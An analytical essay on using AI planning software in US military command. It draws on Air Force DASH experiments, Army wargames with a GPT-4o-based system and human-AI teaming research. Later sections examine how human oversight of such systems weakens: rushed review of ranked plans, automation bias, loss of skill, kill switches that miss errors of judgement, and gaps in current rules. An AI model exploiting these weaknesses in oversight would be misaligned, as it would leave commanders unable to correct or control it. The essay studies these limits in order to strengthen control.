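Even the reported gain in speed varies by source. By General Claude's figures, the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of plans, or 400 times faster per plan, as Breaking Defense calculated. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the series from Cannon, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. He may have averaged the results of several companies' tools or measured more of the process. None of these figures includes the time an officer needs to check the plans.

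### DASH-3 and the human score of 48%

DASH-3 came closest to the work of a planning staff. The software received a target and a matching weapon, and had to work out what else the attack required. A bomber, for example, might approach from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber support and attacks on air defences. The software had to arrange all this into a sequence and specify where every participant would end up.

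Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that software generated courses of action up to 90% faster than people, who typically took around 19 minutes. The report found that 97% of the best system's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those produced by people. The organisers saw no hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant language-model output presented as fact.

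On these figures the best machine did far better than the staff. Ohlund gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had chosen problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or investigating a strange electronic signal. They gave the operators an hour and deliberately put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified approximations of their normal data.

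The problems were also new to the software. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Many of the people forgot or misremembered parts of it, but the best software did not, an advantage that would carry over to war. However, the company behind the winning system had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The software's time of less than a minute excludes this work, much as CADET's time excluded entering the commander's sketch.

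The comparison is also between the best machine and typical people. Henley gives no score for the other systems. If they averaged 75%, for example, software would still have beaten the staff comfortably, but by half the margin. Picking the winner after the test rewards luck as well as quality, which is why the forty invented officers in the river battles would have needed a second round.

The software had handled weather poorly in DASH-2, but DASH-3 hardly tested it on weather. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so people manually announced events such as an airfield closure, and the crew had to work around them.

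The claim that machines plan at least as well as people has good support for one kind of task: combining many known facts, under time pressure, in a field the planners don't know well. Ohlund pointed out that generating courses of action is only one of the thirteen functions, and that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use. An experienced staff working on a familiar problem with its own data would probably score well above 48%, but it is unknown whether it would reach 97%.

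### An enemy who answers back

The laboratory's questions for 2025 did not cover who would have won. A course of action could count as viable if the aircraft had enough fuel, the weapons suited the targets and the timing worked, even though an enemy who expected the attack might still have defeated it. The judges of CADET did not know which plans came from software, but the accounts of DASH do not mention that its graders were also unaware.

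This matters most for the part of command that was hardest to encode. In the invented river example, a program could produce a hundred valid plans for moving the reserve north, all useless if the enemy crosses in the south. A staff that submitted two plans, one of them unworkable, would score 50%, even if the other plan saved the road junction.

The Air Force has since moved in this direction. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) offered companies up to $36,000 each to take part in an experiment in July 2026. The software's tasks included "counter-move assessment", finding gaps in the positioning and supply of forces, and comparing remedies. Ohlund said afterwards that the experiment had focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, he wanted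 to give crews ambiguous problems that had no perfect answer.

Henley's article gives no figures for speed or accuracy, so it doesn't show how well the software performed. Henley does report that the laboratory's own program assessed each run as it happened and showed crews and companies how well they were carrying out the decision process. This is the kind of quick feedback Kahneman and Klein recommend, though it didn't measure whether the decisions defeated the opponent.

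In another experiment, in May 2026, the Air Force linked programs from three companies, using laboratory software to pass data between them. The first program identified what needed attention, the second matched forces to it and the third generated courses of action. Sochia said his team could now handle five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one. Ohlund reported a similar speedup but said the data were still being analyzed. Linking programs makes the test more realistic, but it also lets mistakes spread, since even a perfect weapon match doesn't help if an earlier program has misidentified the target.

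### Language models on Army staffs

The wargames that Wilcox and Metcalf describe, held at the US Army War College in July 2025, went less smoothly. Participants used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. They could hold a conversation with it, whereas the participants in DASH-2 received ranked lists.

In one game set in the Pacific, the instructors initially discouraged a team of staff officers from using Donovan because of what they had seen in earlier trials. As soon as the instructors allowed it, the team asked the machine for a solution. Its plan looked sound but required resources the team didn't have. The officers built on it for half an hour before they noticed the problem. Even then, one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

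Psychologists call this anchoring. A first suggestion pulls later thinking towards it, even when the suggestion is wrong. The officers eventually saw the problem, but later than they might have if they had begun with their own plan. Wilcox and Metcalf therefore advise planners to think a problem through before they consult the machine, and to stop using it whenever they no longer understand the plan.

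In the other game, Army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation. But the students never mentioned Taiwan, which their instructor thought a serious omission, and the machine never prompted them to consider it.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from this that generative AI is incapable by design of abduction, which they argue command requires. They define abduction as finding an explanation for something without precedent, in contrast to induction, which predicts from past cases. The Taiwan game is poor evidence for their conclusion. A connection between China and Taiwan is thoroughly documented, so the model can't have missed it for lack of precedent. The students missed it too, which doesn't show that people are incapable of abduction. A simpler explanation is that neither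 the scenario nor the students' papers raised the subject, and the model used only the material it was given.

The paper describes its evidence as "anecdotal and experiential". GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models are far more capable, so its performance in arithmetic and managing resources is a poor guide to what a staff could use now. The officer's deference to the machine is a more lasting worry, because users would have more reason to stop checking for mistakes as models made fewer of them.

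### From the test site to operations

There is less evidence from actual operations than from experiments, but it concerns results that matter more. In May 2026 Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Operation Epic Fury. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports him saying that his command had turned to its available machine-learning tools in combat out of necessity. If he is right, the tool has already saved aircraft in combat, a benefit that DASH scores could not measure. But his remark is a commander's estimate, because there was no comparison group of crews flying the same missions without the tool.

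The other prominent case is the Maven targeting system. Lacey described its role in the strikes on Iran. Neither case shows a machine sharing a commander's decision about what to do.

In 2025 a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said that only about one in sixty of the department's 3 million people, fewer than 50,000, used AI in their jobs, according to The War Zone. The journalist Patrick Tucker reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026) that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions. Crews can quickly come to accept the tools once they try them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH-3 as a sceptic, told Henley that some of the output amounted to "80% solutions", good enough to build on, as a useful first draft from an assistant would be.

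### Whether a team beats its better member

An officer with software may do better than an officer without it just because the software is good. A partnership is justified on performance only if the pair also does better than the software alone. DASH's first two experiments compared crews with and without software, and its third reported separate scores for software and people. To test whether teams do better than either alone, the organisers would have had to publish scores for people, software and teams on the same problems.

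Researchers outside the military have made that comparison many times. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the machine. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives the example of a judgement task in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

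The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review:

| Comparison | Results combined | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
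| Team against the better of the two | 171 | -0.35 | -0.52 to -0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.53 means the average team does better than about 70% of unaided people, and a gap of -0.35 means it does better than only about 36% of performances by the stronger member alone. These are averages over very different tasks, and individual results vary widely. Few of the experiments tested the AI alone, and those that did may be unusual. The human checks on the AI agents' work were also small. Still, two almost separate bodies of research, on two generations of AI, found similar results.

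An officer who can overrule software will correct some of its mistakes and spoil some of its good decisions. In a hypothetical case, the software alone gets 80 of 100 decisions right. If the officer corrects 10 of the 20 mistakes but spoils 12 of the good decisions, the pair gets 78 right, which is worse than the software alone. If the officer spoils only 4, the pair gets 86 right. The result depends on knowing when to overrule, which is a different skill from deciding well.

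The better the machine, the harder it is for a person to improve on its decisions. If software is right 97 times out of 100, like the best system in DASH-3, an officer who catches all three mistakes but spoils four good plans makes the pair worse than the software alone. The claims in the case for partnership are therefore in tension, because every result that shows machines planning better than people leaves people less to add. Research supports this. In the 2024 review, according to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI worked best on tasks where people outperformed the AI, and on creating content. In the 2026 review, AI helped people most where it was stronger than they were.

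Counting mistakes, however, ignores how much harm each one does. An officer who spoils four adequate plans but stops one attack on friendly troops is probably still worth including. People may also know things the software doesn't, as the crews in DASH-3 did when somebody announced that an airfield had closed. And while it is easy to tell after an experiment whether the staff or the machine did better, it is harder before a battle, so a commander deciding which to trust may reasonably want both.

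Some human-AI teams do outperform both the person and the model working alone. Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. GPT-4o, the model behind Donovan, scored 71% alone. Working with it improved people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points, which put the pair ahead of the model. A much weaker model, which scored 39% alone, still improved people's scores by 16 points. People did better even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

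Riedl and Weidmann also applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received the AI's recommendation and an explanation but couldn't discuss it. On average, those teams also did better than either member alone. But the gains came almost entirely from people deferring to the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. On one of the three tasks, logical reasoning, the teams' advantage over their better member might not have held up with a different set of questions.

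The ranked and often explained weapon lists in DASH-2 look more like the one-way advice than the conversation. If the result carries over, crews would do worse with such a list than without it when the software overlooks the clouds. Conversation doesn't guarantee protection from bad advice either, since the officers in the Pacific game could question Donovan as much as they liked. The officers spent half an hour building on a single plan, whereas Riedl and Weidmann's participants answered separate multiple-choice questions, so a mistake on one was less likely to affect the next.

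Improving how people and machines work together may be easier than improving the machine. In the 2026 review, teams did better relative to their stronger member when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments differed in other ways that could explain this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 review and found that teams did better when people learned the outcome of their decisions and the AI explained its advice. In a headquarters, it is easy to provide explanations but hard to show people the outcomes of their decisions, for the same reasons that it is hard to learn good judgement from war.

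### From a better team to a shared decision

Even if further trials show that officers working with machines outperform either alone against opponents who adapt, it would not follow that the two should have an equal say. In all these experiments the person could ignore the machine, so any benefit came from using it as a decision aid. A result may favour dividing the work, but a commander can do that with a subordinate without giving them equal authority.

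The Air Force's own statements differ on how large a part software should play in decisions. The laboratory complained in 2025 that existing projects offered only decision support, and it wanted software that would assist with or automate the decisions themselves. In the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Colonel Teina Stallings-Lilly likewise described the department as moving beyond simple decision support. Yet Ohlund compared the software to a good staff officer, who prepares "the highest quality menu of decisions" for the commander with the authority to choose. In that role, the software would have a great deal of influence over decisions without making them.

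A test of equal partnership would need a group that no trial has yet included, in which an order could go out only if both the commander and the machine agreed. The other groups would be commanders planning with their staffs alone, software planning alone, and commanders receiving advice they were free to reject. All the groups would face the same live opponents and be scored on the results of the battles. The organisers would have to choose the commanders with care, because Riedl and Weidmann found that the people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. Skill at working out what the AI knows predicted success with it but not success alone. The organisers therefore could not tell from an officer's excellent record of command whether that officer might be a poor partner for a machine.

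## Whether human control survives

In the Air Force trials and the Army's war games, an officer could always reject what the software proposed. That right provides control only if the officer can tell that a proposal is bad and has time to change it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in a decision by their place in a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts unsupervised once someone has switched it on. In the invented river example, the order to move the reserve might wait for the brigade commander's approval, go out after ten minutes unless the commander cancels it, or go straight to the battalion.

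Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" come from debates about weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* matches them to the categories in US policy. A semi-autonomous weapon, with a human in the loop, attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A supervised weapon has an operator on the loop who can halt an attack. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Actual usage is looser. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

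A person can be in the loop and still have no idea whether to press the button. The British campaign group Article 36 brought a more demanding phrase, "meaningful human control", into the debate in 2013. Definitions vary, but a person who has such control needs four things:

- Time to consider a proposal before it takes effect.
- Information about the facts that matter, including any that the machine left out.
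- Competence to recognise a bad proposal, which takes knowledge of the machine as well as of battle.
- Authority to refuse, with the refusal taking effect. A commander whose career suffers after every refusal has this only on paper.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. The platoon was twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, and intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking it and closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to engage. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

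No machine took part in that decision, and Ramos had the authority and the training to make it. He lacked the one piece of information that would have shown the others to be misleading. He thinks software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But every input he had supported firing, so the software would have needed additional information, such as a display of where each Ranger was. Without it, the software would probably have recommended firing too. Ramos's approval would then have looked like an independent check, although it relied on the same evidence.

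### Three hundred solutions and one officer

Two of the programs in DASH-2 each produced about 300 solutions per problem and, as Henley reported, handled roughly 20 problems in an hour. At a minute per solution, an officer would need five hours to review one problem and 100 hours to review all 20. An officer keeping up with the software would have three minutes per problem, enough to check three solutions or to glance at all 300 for 0.6 seconds each.

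One reply is that nobody would work this way, because the software can rank its solutions so that the officer needs to look at only the first few. In three minutes the officer can look at three solutions, which is the whole short list.

But the ranking then discards 297 solutions that no person has looked at, and whoever wrote it has made much of the decision. Suppose the program at the river ranks plans by expected losses. A plan that risks a battalion to hold the bridge might come fortieth, and the commander would never learn that it existed. A flaw in the program, such as ignoring cloud, can also affect every plan on the short list.

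Commanders can recover some control over the ranking by approving its criteria beforehand, as they already do when a staff compares courses of action. They could also require the short list to contain plans that differ in kind rather than variations of one idea.

Another safeguard is to add a few randomly chosen discarded plans to the short list. If the commander would prefer one in ten of the discarded plans to anything on the short list, a random five would have a 41% chance (1 - 0.9⁵) of including at least one of them, and a random ten would have a 65% chance. But checking even five extra plans at a minute each would take five minutes, and only three are available for the whole problem, so the commander has to either take longer or check less.

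### What a review is worth

Even with enough time, an officer will miss some bad plans and reject some good ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that the officer catches half of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. The results would depend heavily on the software.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of good plans and half of bad ones. If 97 of 100 plans are good, as with the best system in DASH-3, the reviewer accepts about 92.2 good plans and 1.5 bad ones, so 1.6% of the accepted plans are bad. If only 70 are good, the rate for one of the DASH-2 programs, the reviewer accepts 66.5 good plans and 15 bad ones, so 18% of the accepted plans are bad.

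| Good plans from the software | Bad plans without review | Bad among those accepted, if the reviewer catches half | Bad among those accepted, if the reviewer catches a tenth | Rejections that are mistakes, if the reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 76% |
| 70% | 30% | 18% | 29% | 19% |

At twenty decisions an hour, a reviewer using the better software would let a bad plan through about once every three hours. With the worse software, the reviewer would let through nearly four an hour, so a human check doesn't make poor software safe.

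With the better software, about three out of four rejections are mistakes. An officer who learns this will probably start rejecting fewer plans. Whether that is wise depends on the stakes. The reviewer rejects 4.85 good plans for every 1.5 bad ones caught, so the review is worthwhile if a bad plan does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as losing a good one. A plan that attacks friendly troops easily does that much harm, but one that slightly lengthens a supply route may not.

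### How much people check

The calculation assumes the reviewer is always equally vigilant, but people check less when a machine seems to be checking for them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it doesn't flag.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When it gave wrong advice, about 65% followed it, even though other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. The subjects were students rather than officers, but the comparison shows that a good aid can make people worse at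 noticing events it fails to flag.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If officers are similar, a short introductory course might lead them to trust AI too much. But the study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it can't show what training would do, and its participants were members of the public.

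At the Army War College, staff officers spent half an hour building on a machine's unworkable plan. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen after the Patriot software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

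The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had too little time, information and relevant competence. Even a sceptical crew would have had only a minute and the same incomplete information, so automation bias alone does not explain the Tornado's loss.

Armies could measure how closely their officers check plans by including some with known faults in exercises. Airport security services do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. The exercises would give each headquarters a real figure to replace the invented 50% above. Officers would also have a reason to keep looking, because they would know that some of the plans were bad.

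### Losing the skill to check

Even an attentive officer may lose the ability to judge plans after years of letting software write them. The best evidence comes from other professions. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hands-on flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed, and commanding a brigade consists almost entirely of mental tasks.

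A medical study found a decline after a much shorter exposure. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the software found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

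Officers may have less skill to lose, because most get little practice at battlefield decisions. But an army that stops practising will also run out of the experts these programs depend on. CADET's developers needed a retired officer to correct its plans, knowledge engineers needed experts to interview, and In the Moment needs medics whose priorities are worth measuring. Officers who had always started from a machine's draft would be poor replacements. If developers trained a new model on those officers' decisions, it would partly learn the old model's habits, including mistakes the officers had missed.

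This outcome is avoidable. Chess players now train with programs far stronger than any human, and a good simulator could give officers the frequent, quick feedback that war doesn't provide. Whether officers keep their skill depends on whether they decide before seeing the machine's answer. Wilcox and Metcalf's advice to think before consulting the machine would protect skill as well as guard against anchoring. But it takes time, which headquarters bought the software to save. An army could keep the fast method for operations and require staffs to plan some exercises by hand, even though a full division plan would again take two days.

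### Whether a kill switch is enough

People who want to delegate more to machines often reply that a person can always turn the machine off. McClure's proposed machine commander had an off switch. If the switch is enough to preserve human control, the human commander doesn't need time to review each plan, only the ability to stop a machine that has gone wrong.

The switch protects people only if somebody notices the machine's mistake in time to correct it. Suppose that at midnight the machine sends the reserve battalion from the northern bridge to the southern ford, a three-hour drive. A staff officer becomes suspicious at 2.00 and needs half an hour to convince the commander. When the commander throws the switch at 2.30, the battalion is two and a half hours from the bridge, so it gets back at 5.00. If the enemy starts to cross there at 4.00, the battalion returns too late, even though the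 switch worked.

A gun firing at an empty sky is easy to notice, but a plausible plan based on a wrong guess about the enemy looks the same as a good one until the enemy moves. Switches therefore work much better against malfunctions than against errors of judgement, which are the main danger in a machine that makes command decisions.

Turning the machine off also carries risks. If it was tracking three battalions, their ammunition and the artillery's targets, the staff must take over all this work in the middle of a battle, perhaps without having done it for years. A commander who expects the takeover to be chaotic will hesitate to switch the machine off, and will hesitate more as the headquarters comes to depend on the software. Switching off Phalanx leaves a ship without its last defence against the next missile.

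The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system on which US forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a sensible precaution, since an enemy might seize a company's remote switch, or the company might use it at the wrong moment. But it also means that a company that discovers a dangerous fault can only warn of it, not shut the system down on its own initiative, even though its staff know the model best.

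The memorandum defines controllability more broadly than having a switch, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Monitoring outcomes directly addresses the weak premise. At the river, it might mean an alert whenever the reserve moves away from the latest enemy sightings, which would have given the staff officer reason to be suspicious at midnight instead of two o'clock.

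### Who answers for a shared decision

Suppose the machine recommends defending the ford, the commander approves after three minutes, and the enemy crosses at the bridge. The commander will be the first to answer for the mistake. But the division may have ordered the brigade to decide within three minutes. An acquisition office may have bought the software without testing it on a frozen river, and the company that made it may have known of the weakness. If so, they all share responsibility with the commander, and each can blame the others.

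The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be nobody we can fairly blame for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. He reasoned that the programmers couldn't predict its actions, the commander couldn't control them, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow was writing about machines that choose their own targets. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation is easier to blame fairly, but less so if the commander had no real chance to assess it.

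One reply is that somebody decided to use the machine in those conditions and can answer for that decision. US policy takes this approach. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons must do so with appropriate care and under the law of war. The rule works well when an officer uses software known to be unreliable, but less well when a system that passed every test fails in a way nobody foresaw.

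An army could declare one person responsible for everything, as navies hold a captain answerable when a ship runs aground even if the captain was asleep. This gives that person a strong reason to be careful, but no more time or information. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a human operator a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. After the shooting in Khowst, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. His readiness to accept blame was admirable, but it could not have given him the information he lacked.

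Congress has been considering more precise arrangements. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a House draft of the annual defence bill that calls for procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. These could be three different people, and an inquiry would need to know what each of them saw. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. With such records, an inquiry into the river decision could at least tell whether the commander ignored a warning or never received one.

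A machine acting as an equal partner would fit badly into the chain of command, which the White House's memorandum defines as a "succession of individuals" through which authority passes. A machine with a binding vote would hold some of that authority without being one of those individuals, and no superior could discipline it.

### Whether machines would do less harm

All this assumes that human control is worth preserving, which some people doubt because humans make so many mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot has no fear or anger and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until it is surer of a target. The White House also expects AI to enable precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians".

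Ramos disagrees, at least about ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which by inferring the child's intentions. Software, in his view, only compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the sky or on the open ocean, where fewer things can cause errors, but argues that in close combat AI "structurally cannot" replace a person.

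That claim goes further than his evidence. People also misread such scenes, as his own platoon did, and a system that makes fewer mistakes would protect more children whether or not it understands what a child is. Settling the question would require researchers to compare the mistakes of people and machines in the same situations, scored by someone who knew who was there. Even if machines did better on average, a flaw in shared software could repeat the same mistake in every platoon at once.

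Software that makes fewer mistakes per decision can still cause more harm in total if it leads to more strikes. Suppose people plan 1,000 strikes and 4%, or 40, hit the wrong target. If software halves the error rate to 2% but speeds up planning enough to allow 4,000 strikes, 80 will hit the wrong target. Whether greater precision reduces total harm therefore depends on how commanders use the speed.

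Much of the benefit may be possible without giving up human control. Software that warns a platoon leader of friendly troops near the target, and holds fire until he confirms, could prevent accidents like the one in Khowst without having any authority to start an attack. The software would sometimes be wrong, and the delay might get people killed when a real enemy is about to fire, so the platoon leader would still need a way to override it.

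### The rules in late 2026

The main US rule on autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explains, in a passage that Basumallik and colleagues quote, that a person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The directive therefore permits a human to be out of the loop after that decision.

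The directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement for an urgent military need. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days why it issued a waiver and how long it expects the waiver to last.

The directive governs functions in weapon systems, so it doesn't cover a program that advises a commander where to put a reserve battalion. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. Under that definition, the directive would probably cover targeting systems such as Maven, but it might still not cover a program that only proposes where battalions should go.

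The directive's wording may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it by 3 September and to review it every year after that. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over force.

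The memorandum containing that order applies more broadly than the directive, to AI throughout the national security agencies, including AI used to advise commanders. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it doesn't require a person to approve, or even see, any particular decision. It does hold commanders accountable, but in a passage about free speech, surveillance and privacy, not the results of a battle.

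In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". The Pentagon also adopted the position that companies must allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association called unprecedented coercive actions against it. The "any lawful use" policy covers advice as well as weapons, and because few laws restrict how a commander takes advice, it leaves the armed forces largely free to decide how much influence a planning program should have.

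Two parts of the 2026 act do apply to decision aids. One creates a committee of senior officials whose responsibilities include guardrails to maintain appropriate human decision-making. The committee is due to report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The other part requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A program that only one division's planning staff uses could fall below that number, however important its advice.

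The drafts for fiscal year 2027 would add more requirements. The Senate committee's version, completed on 10 June, would require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or shut a system down, fail-safes for manual control and adequate monitoring data. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work against adaptive adversaries, although the proposed budget would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It still mainly covers the use of force, and Congress could change any of these provisions in the final bill.

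International texts cover machine advice more explicitly, but they are not binding. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted one resolution on lethal autonomous weapons and another on military AI in general. In the second, it asked the secretary-general for a report focused on areas other than those weapons, which would include planning and decision support. The REAIM summits, at which governments discuss responsible military AI, also cover all military uses of AI. Sixty-one countries endorsed the 2024 REAIM *Blueprint for Action*, under which people remain accountable for the effects of military AI and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the new text, and the United States and China did not.

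| Rule | Legal force | Covers weapons | Covers advice to commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Binding on the Pentagon | Yes | No |
| June 2026 memorandum | Binding on US agencies | Yes | Yes, but requires no human approval |
| Defence act for 2026 | Law | Yes, through notice of waivers | Partly, through assessment of widely used systems |
| Drafts for 2027, as of June 2026 | None unless enacted | Yes | Mainly where AI bears on the use of force |
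| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Not binding | Yes | No |
| UN resolution on military AI | Not binding | Not its focus | Yes |
| REAIM blueprint | Not binding | Yes | Yes |

These rules therefore give little help to a US brigade commander who has three minutes to choose from a ranked list. Some require the software to be reliable or somebody to be accountable, but none sets a minimum time for considering a plan or specifies who may write the ranking.
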